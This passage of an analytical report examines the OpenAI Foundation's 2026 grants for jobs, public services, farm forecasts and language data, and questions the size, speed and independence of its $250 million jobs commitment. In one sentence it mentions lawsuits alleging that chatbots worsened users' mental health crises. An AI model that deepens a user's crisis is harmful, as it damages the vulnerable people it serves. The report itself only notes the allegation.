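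Some of the funders are cutting jobs. The Times noted that Workday and IBM, which both support Raise Us, had cited AI as a reason for deep cuts. Axios gave Amazon as an example of the industry's mixed record because it spent more than $1 billion on training while speeding up the automation of its warehouses. A pilot at such a company could be very informative if it compared layoffs in participating teams with layoffs in similar teams that did not take part.

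Sam Manning, who co-wrote the study of which workers are least able to adapt to AI, told the Times that pilots within states were a good way to learn what works for different people. Jane Oates, who ran federal employment programs under President Obama, was more skeptical. She said states as different as Texas and Massachusetts had already found ways to raise private money and work with employers, and she doubted that Raimondo had looked at what they had done.

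Raise Us does not cover the Foundation's other aim, sharing AI's gains. Raimondo told Chalfant that Raise Us did not plan to enter the national tax debate and that government ownership of companies made her personally "queasy". She and her colleagues do not favor a universal basic income because they think work provides more than wages. Jack Malde, a workforce specialist who was about to join the Windfall Trust, an AI-focused think tank, told the Times that long-term income support might be necessary even if the pilots succeeded.

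Since the launch, Raise Us has mostly announced money and partners. On 31 July it began a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to help states develop AI policy. *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States' Efforts* (Peck, 2026) explains that the association can pass lessons from the pilots to every governor, including more than 20 who will take office in 2027. In late October Raise Us brought more than 50 leaders from technology, unions, universities and government together at Brown University.

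It had apparently not published results from any pilot by early December. This is unsurprising after five months, since the best study of American wage insurance followed workers for four years.

### Grants to charities and cities

The Foundation opened applications for its second People-First AI Fund on 15 June and awarded $50 million on 1 October. The 163 recipients are in 35 states and Washington, D.C., and the average grant is about $307,000, up from $195,000 in the main round of the first fund. The grants are again unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI products or none.

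The new fund has less to do with jobs than the old one because economic opportunity is no longer one of its purposes. Its 2026 priorities are community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. *Committing to communities*, the OpenAI Foundation's call for applications, lists less paperwork for frontline staff and better access for hard-to-reach people among its aims for support services.

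The Foundation highlighted three of the support organizations. Two offer legal or housing help that a person who loses a job might need, though none of the three is a training or job search service. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance gives free legal help to Californians facing poverty or unstable housing, and is testing AI to handle new requests and provide information in several languages. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that would help renters understand their rent records and deal with an eviction. The third grantee, the Library Foundation of Los Angeles, supports a 73-location library system that offers free access to AI, which job seekers could use to write applications.

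The third support organization, the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, helps rural schools claim public money for students' mental health care. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the institute's use of AI for office work helped partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and triple the number of students receiving care. It is hard to know how much of this was due to AI without a comparison with similar schools. The work is relevant to the Foundation's interest in better public services because eligible people can also miss out on unemployment benefits when the paperwork takes too long.

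In an update on the $50 million fund, the OpenAI Foundation counted it toward the $1 billion plan. That plan has a separate area for jobs, which is a good reason not to count the fund as part of the commitment on jobs.

Two weeks after the awards, on 14 October, the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million initiative to improve city services with AI. Nonprofits and other civil society institutions that work with city governments anywhere in the world could apply for grants of $500,000 to $2 million, so the money would pay for 25 to 100 grants. The launch announcement gives only the joint total, so the OpenAI Foundation's share is unclear.

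Applicants could choose from four areas: economic mobility (people's chances of moving up to a higher income), public health, environmental resilience and civic engagement. Under economic mobility, an applicant might propose a tool that helps a city's job center find suitable vacancies for laid-off clerks. However, none of the earlier projects that the Rockefeller Foundation plans to expand involves jobs. They warn residents of floods in Rio de Janeiro, forecast dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia, and help Cape Town communicate with its residents.

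The two foundations hope to reach up to 100 million people with $50 million, or 50 cents each. That could be realistic for flood alerts, because sending one more message costs almost nothing. Intensive help for workers costs far more. Per Scholas spent $4,459 per person on IT training, and at that rate the full $50 million would train about 11,200 people.

Applications were due to close on 29 November, so the foundations had little time to choose winners by early December. Cities Deliver fits the May promise to fund AI for public services, and the Foundation could reasonably have paid for it from the $250 million. But the Foundation's spokesperson at the launch was Anna Makanju, who heads a different program, Civil Society and Philanthropy. She introduced that program in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* with a $100 million commitment to health, and described the Foundation's work on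 jobs and the economy as a separate effort.

### Forecasts for farmers and AI in more languages

Makanju's team is also putting $60 million into weather and crop disease forecasts for small farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa. The Foundation announced this between late August and the end of September. It hopes to reach 100 million farmers within three years, through governments and charities.

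A reliable forecast of when the monsoon actually begins can protect a farmer's income. Farmers who plant after early rain may lose the crop if the rain stops, and a forecast lets them wait. Traditional forecasting models need supercomputers that many poorer countries can't afford, while AI models can be as accurate with far less computing power, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*.

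The money goes to six organizations with different tasks:

- The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, will help national weather agencies adapt AI models to local farming.
- CIMMYT, an international research center for maize and wheat, will improve forecasts of wheat disease.
- Precision Development and Digital Green will turn forecasts into advice and send it to farmers, mainly by phone.
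- AIM for Scale will look for governments and development banks to keep paying for the service.

The Foundation cites several randomized trials in which farmers who received forecasts changed what they planted or how much they invested, in ways that can raise incomes. This is better evidence than most new uses of AI have. Reaching 100 million people will be harder, because Digital Green's app has about 2.1 million users. Most farmers would have to get forecasts in other ways, such as text messages from their governments.

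The program addresses one of Siddarth and Zaremba's concerns, that AI should help people in low- and middle-income countries who have little access to expertise. It spreads the benefits of AI by making a useful service cheap, without sharing an AI company's profits. Farmers gain only if the forecasts are good and someone keeps sending them. The Foundation did not mention the $250 million when it announced the grants.

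The OpenAI Foundation's work on voice technology has a similar purpose. On 21 September, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organizations, including the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Google. The coalition wants more than 3 billion people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Around the same time, the OpenAI Foundation published a post, "Broadening the benefits of AI, starting with voice", which was probably about related work.

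AI models learn much of their language from the internet, where many languages barely appear. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, gives an example from Malawi. If a pregnant woman says her water has broken, a model could translate this as "thrown away water", and a clinic might miss the start of labor. Better recordings and texts would reduce such mistakes. Google is already paying for more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India.

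Voice tools could also help a worker who cannot read well to apply for a benefit or ask about a job. Someone would have to build that service, and the coalition mainly coordinates work on the languages themselves. In September its members were still deciding how to govern it. It is unclear how much the OpenAI Foundation promised.

### Grants from the company

OpenAI has funded some economic research itself. In September it was supporting 14 projects worldwide, chosen from more than 400 submissions to an April call for proposals. *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes the grants as part of the company's commitment to economic opportunity and to helping society adapt to AI. That call was probably the one in OpenAI's April policy paper, which also drew more than 400 responses.

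One of the 14 projects is a model of how people respond to cash handouts, built by four researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The researchers will receive $100,000, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's products. If every project received the same amount, the round would cost $1.4 million.

The researchers have spending and income records from 2023 to 2025 for more than a million users of a South Korean budgeting app. They remove names and bank account numbers and put amounts into broad ranges, so that several users share each profile. AI agents based on these profiles then simulate how households would respond to a new government policy.

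The model is meant to estimate how much *extra* spending a handout causes, which is harder than counting what people buy with it. Suppose each person gets a $100 voucher and spends it all on groceries. If they would have bought $70 of those groceries anyway, and now save that $70, the voucher has added only $30 to spending.

South Korea issued two rounds of handouts, in July and September 2025, that recipients had to spend in certain shops by the end of November. The researchers will compare the model's predictions with what people spent. This is a good test if they don't train the model on records from after July.

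Even a successful test would cover only part of what a government needs to know about a basic income, because the handouts were temporary and the spending records cannot directly show whether people would work fewer hours. The researchers want the tool to work for any population by February 2027 and plan to release it as open source, so other economists could check it against data from places such as Alaska.

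The project resembles the world-simulator that the Foundation suggested for its Econ Lab, but the two have different funders. Once the Singapore model is public, the lab could learn from it at little cost.

The company also has a £1 million partnership with the King's Trust, a British charity that helps young people find work and training, and runs OpenWorks, a program for small businesses. The King's Trust is a sensible partner if AI is making first jobs harder to find, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results for workers aged 22 to 25 suggest. Helping small businesses use AI could create jobs if the businesses grow, or reduce them if owners use AI instead of hiring.

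### Keeping the sums apart

None of the programs in the table has a known link to the Foundation's $250 million for jobs. The 2026 People-First fund, Cities Deliver, the farm forecasts and the health commitment add up to $260 million, but the similarity is a coincidence and does not mean the Foundation has already spent the jobs money. Part of the $260 million may come from the Rockefeller Foundation.

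| Program | Payer | Sum | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise Us | OpenAI Foundation and many others | Over $735 million promised; Foundation's share undisclosed | 25 June | Working with four states; no published results |
| Civil society work on health | OpenAI Foundation | $100 million | By August | Committed |
| Farm forecasts | OpenAI Foundation | $60 million | August or September | Six recipients named |
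| Language coalition | 60 partners, including the OpenAI Foundation | Foundation's share unclear | 21 September | Five-year goal set |
| People-First AI Fund, second round | OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | 1 October | Awarded to 163 nonprofits |
| Cities Deliver | OpenAI Foundation and Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million together | 14 October | Applications due by 29 November; no known winners |
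| Global call for projects | OpenAI, the company | $100,000 for the Singapore project; total unclear | Call in April, grants reported in September | 14 projects chosen |
| King's Trust partnership | OpenAI, the company | £1 million | 2026 | Announced |
| OpenWorks | OpenAI, the company | Unclear | 2026 | Announced |

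## Whether the money is large and independent enough

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026. The Times based this on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which valued its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion. Harvard University and the Gates Foundation both have less, according to the Times passage quoted by Slashdot, which also says the OpenAI Foundation's figure has almost certainly risen since.

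The filing runs only to the end of December 2025, so it includes that year's $41 million in grants but not the $1 billion that the Foundation approved from about April 2026. The $1 billion figure must come from another source, probably the Foundation. 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese-language news item, gives the figure directly after a statement from a Foundation spokesperson.

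The Foundation does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $1 billion, but its larger announcements in 2026 account for about half. They include $100 million for life sciences and more than $130 million for AI resilience, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). They also include up to $270 million in total for the health work of the civil society program, the farm forecasts, the People-First grants and Cities Deliver. The other half could include grants for work on jobs, but there is no public evidence that it does.

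The Foundation also had to find the several hundred million dollars in cash that it paid out in 2026. Its funds fell from $21.1 million to $14 million during 2024, according to its tax return for that year. It must have raised most of the money since then, but it is unclear how.

### What $250 million would buy

The commitment on jobs is about 0.15% of the $167 billion. For a household with $200,000 in savings, the same fraction would be $300.

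The table shows how many people $250 million could help at the costs of the programs described earlier. It does not include the cost of setting up a new program.

| Use of the money | Cost per person | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up's training and internships | $23,135 | 10,800 |
| $1,000 a month in cash for a year | $12,000 | 20,800 |
| Wage insurance at TAA's maximum payment | $10,000 | 25,000 |
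| Per Scholas's IT training | $4,459 | 56,100 |
| Wage insurance at TAA's average cost per eligible worker | $3,100 | 80,600 |
| Nevada's job search meetings | $290 | 862,000 |

The two estimates for wage insurance differ so much because many eligible workers never claimed it and most of those who did received less than the maximum. For office workers with higher salaries, the cost per person would probably be closer to $10,000. At that price the Foundation could insure 25,000 people, fewer than a fifth of the 142,393 job cuts that US employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

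Government programs are much larger. Congress gave states about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2024 to train displaced workers and help them look for jobs. States paid roughly $35 billion in regular unemployment benefits in 2024, so $250 million would have covered less than three days of those benefits.

But $250 million is a lot for research. It is six times the total that participants in the OpenResearch basic income trial received. It could also pay for a wage insurance trial large enough to show how employers respond. Suppose the Foundation chose 100 towns with 20,000 workers each and offered insurance in 50 of them. If 2% of workers lost their jobs each year and insuring each of those workers cost $3,100, three years of insurance would cost $186 million. That would leave $64 million for staff and evaluation.

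### Other funders

Anthropic committed its initial $200 million for economic research two weeks after the Foundation's announcement. Huamani reported that Anthropic also promised $150 million for fellowships for people early in their careers to help bring the benefits of AI to American communities. The company gave few other details.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American funders including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years. None of the ten is a leading AI developer, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy presented the coalition as an effort to curb AI developers' influence. But jobs are only one of its interests. In September 2026 it invited American nonprofits to apply for a total of $10 million in grants for education, for labor and the economy, and for the arts and humanities (Humanity AI (2026)).

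| Funder | Sum | Period | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No deadline | Jobs and sharing AI's gains | A charity whose wealth is almost all OpenAI stock |
| Anthropic | $200 million | None announced | Research on AI's economic effects | An AI company |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | The economy, education, culture and security | Ten philanthropic funders |

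The Foundation's commitment is similar in size to its competitors' efforts, although Raise Us, which the Foundation also supports, has raised far more in pledges. If Humanity AI spent a third of its money on labor and the economy, that would come to about $33 million a year.

The two organizations tied to AI developers have together promised $450 million for work on AI and the economy. Many economists in this field may soon depend on one of them for grants. Humanity AI matters partly because it gives researchers and worker groups another source of funding. Its open call welcomes projects that challenge harmful uses of AI and gives priority to projects that use open models over closed ones such as those behind ChatGPT.

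### Too small and too slow

The best-known critics of the Foundation's giving spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026, four months before the $250 million commitment. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California funder that supports low-income workers, called the first $40.5 million "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". The $250 million is about six times as large, but Howard was comparing the amount with OpenAI's resources, which have also grown.

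A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year under the 5% rule. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in eight months works out to $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of $167 billion, and that counts approvals rather than payments. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. Reclassifying it would raise its payout and might also force it to give up the stake that pays for its grants, because US law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a business's voting stock.

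In its defense, the Foundation would find it hard to raise $8.4 billion a year while OpenAI remains private. That is more than half of the $15 billion OpenAI raised from investors in November. But the Foundation has already pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience without first selling that much stock, so a lack of cash does not explain why jobs received 1% as much.

Siddarth and Zaremba called the $250 million "initial" and planned to use it for pilots, which need less money than relief. That is a good answer to the objection that the sum is too small, if a larger sum follows successful pilots. The Foundation has not said what results would lead it to spend more, or whether it expects governments to take over.

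The program has also been slow to start. The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and still had none in late June, according to Inside Philanthropy. Some delay is reasonable, because researchers may learn nothing from a trial that starts without a proper comparison group. A staff shortage may also have contributed. But the Foundation took only three and a half months to open the second People-First AI Fund to applicants and choose 163 recipients. It could have issued an open call for employment pilots on a similar schedule.

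### Good publicity for OpenAI

Catherine Bracy, founder of the nonprofit TechEquity, told the Chronicle that the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. On this view, a larger commitment would not help, because the company's leaders would still decide where the money went.

OpenAI had several reasons to want good publicity. When the Foundation announced its $1 billion plan in March, Fortune (2026) noted that communities worried that data centers would raise electricity prices, and that lawsuits alleged chatbots had worsened mental health crises. The $250 million followed in May, days before Sanders called for a 50% tax on AI companies and shortly before OpenAI filed to go public.

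However, the timing is weak evidence of motive. The Foundation had listed jobs among its priorities two months earlier, and OpenAI would have been under pressure in almost any month of 2026. A gift can also be good publicity and still be useful. A better test is whether the Foundation pays for work that could embarrass OpenAI or cost it money, such as a study of layoffs at companies that buy its products.

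There is some encouraging evidence from before the commitment that funded groups can stay independent. The OpenResearch team published disappointing results on basic income although it had funding from the nonprofit. PICO California received its People-First grant while it belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition of more than 60 organizations that had criticized the restructuring. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the grant did not restrict its advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

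During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about their organizing and funding, and looked for links to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, called the subpoenas "distressing". An organization that remembers them may hesitate to criticize OpenAI, even if its grant agreement allows it to.

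Some critics made a similar complaint in late 2025, when OpenAI offered $2 million for studies of AI's harms. They called this "grantwashing" and feared that it would give researchers a conflict of interest without funding enough work to address the largest risks. A $250 million program could pay for much better studies, but it could also make more researchers dependent on OpenAI's goodwill.

### Wealth that depends on AI

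Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, presents its financial tie to OpenAI as an advantage: the more "OpenAI succeeds as a company", the more the Foundation's stake is worth and the more it can give away. This could work like insurance for displaced workers. If employers replace many people with OpenAI's products, the company's shares should rise, and the Foundation would have more money when more people needed help.

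The insurance would fail if workers lost their jobs for another reason, such as a recession caused by a crash in AI stocks. It could also fail if a competitor's products replaced the workers. Eyes on OpenAI planned to press the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI valuations collapse. Selling some OpenAI stock would protect future grants and reduce the Foundation's financial stake in its grantees' findings.

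That interest is large compared with the program. A policy that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion on its $140.2 billion of equity, more than five times the jobs commitment. Taxes on AI profits, windfall mechanisms and compulsory public stakes could all lower the company's value by much more than 1%, and Siddarth and Zaremba want to study measures of this kind. An economist funded by the Foundation who recommended such a tax would be arguing against the funder's interests.

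The pressure could sometimes favor bleak findings. A study predicting that AI will soon do most office work might alarm voters but please investors, because it implies huge sales for OpenAI. The safest course is to fund economists who disagree and have people without a stake in OpenAI choose them.

A funder's outlook can also affect which research questions it supports. Zaremba told Heath that "there is no way to align electricity" and that society needs to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took this to mean that OpenAI sees AI's advance as inevitable. A funder with that view may pay for many studies of how workers can adapt but few of whether employers should automate more slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed incentives to slow or reduce job losses. The closest idea in the Foundation's plans is giving workers agency over how employers use AI.

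### What would protect independent work

A right to publish is the most basic protection for a researcher. A grant agreement can let researchers publish their results without the funder's approval and require them to register their methods before they see any data. Siddarth and Zaremba said they wanted an "independent, well-resourced ecosystem", but they did not say grantees could publish findings the Foundation disliked. PICO's freedom to campaign is a good sign, but its grant was for general support, and a research contract may have different terms.

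Outside evaluators would help in a similar way. An organization that runs a pilot has an interest in its success, so a university or research firm should choose the comparison group and analyze the results. The announcement calls for rigorous evaluation but does not specify who would do it. The head of the Econ Lab would choose its projects and decide which outside economists should become "collaborators, grantees, or hires". An economist hoping for a job there would have a reason to avoid criticizing the lab's work. An outside panel could reduce that problem by reviewing the largest grants.

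Disclosure would let others check who receives the money. US charities must list their larger grants to American organizations in their annual tax returns, but these returns appear late. The OpenAI Foundation's filing for 2025 became news only in December 2026. If the next one takes as long, the public may not see a full list of the 2026 grants until late 2027. The Foundation can publish names sooner, as it did for all 163 recipients of the second People-First AI Fund on the day it announced them, but it has not promised to do so for the jobs program. A useful public list would include each grant's amount, purpose and length, and whether it came from the $250 million.

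As of June, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter still had a vote on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the two organizations were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman held no equity in OpenAI as of June, according to Inside Philanthropy, but he ran the company and helped govern the Foundation.

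Bell prefers the model California used in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Their charitable assets went to new institutions with their own boards, including the California Endowment. Critics of OpenAI's arrangement point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the maker of well-known diabetes and weight-loss drugs but has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year.

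OpenAI can argue for some overlap between the two boards, because directors who know the company well may be better at holding it to its mission. But they do not need that knowledge to choose between a wage insurance trial in Ohio and a training program in Texas. The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI and place the $250 million in a separate fund, whose board would include labor economists and worker representatives but no directors from the company. The Foundation has not announced a plan to do this.
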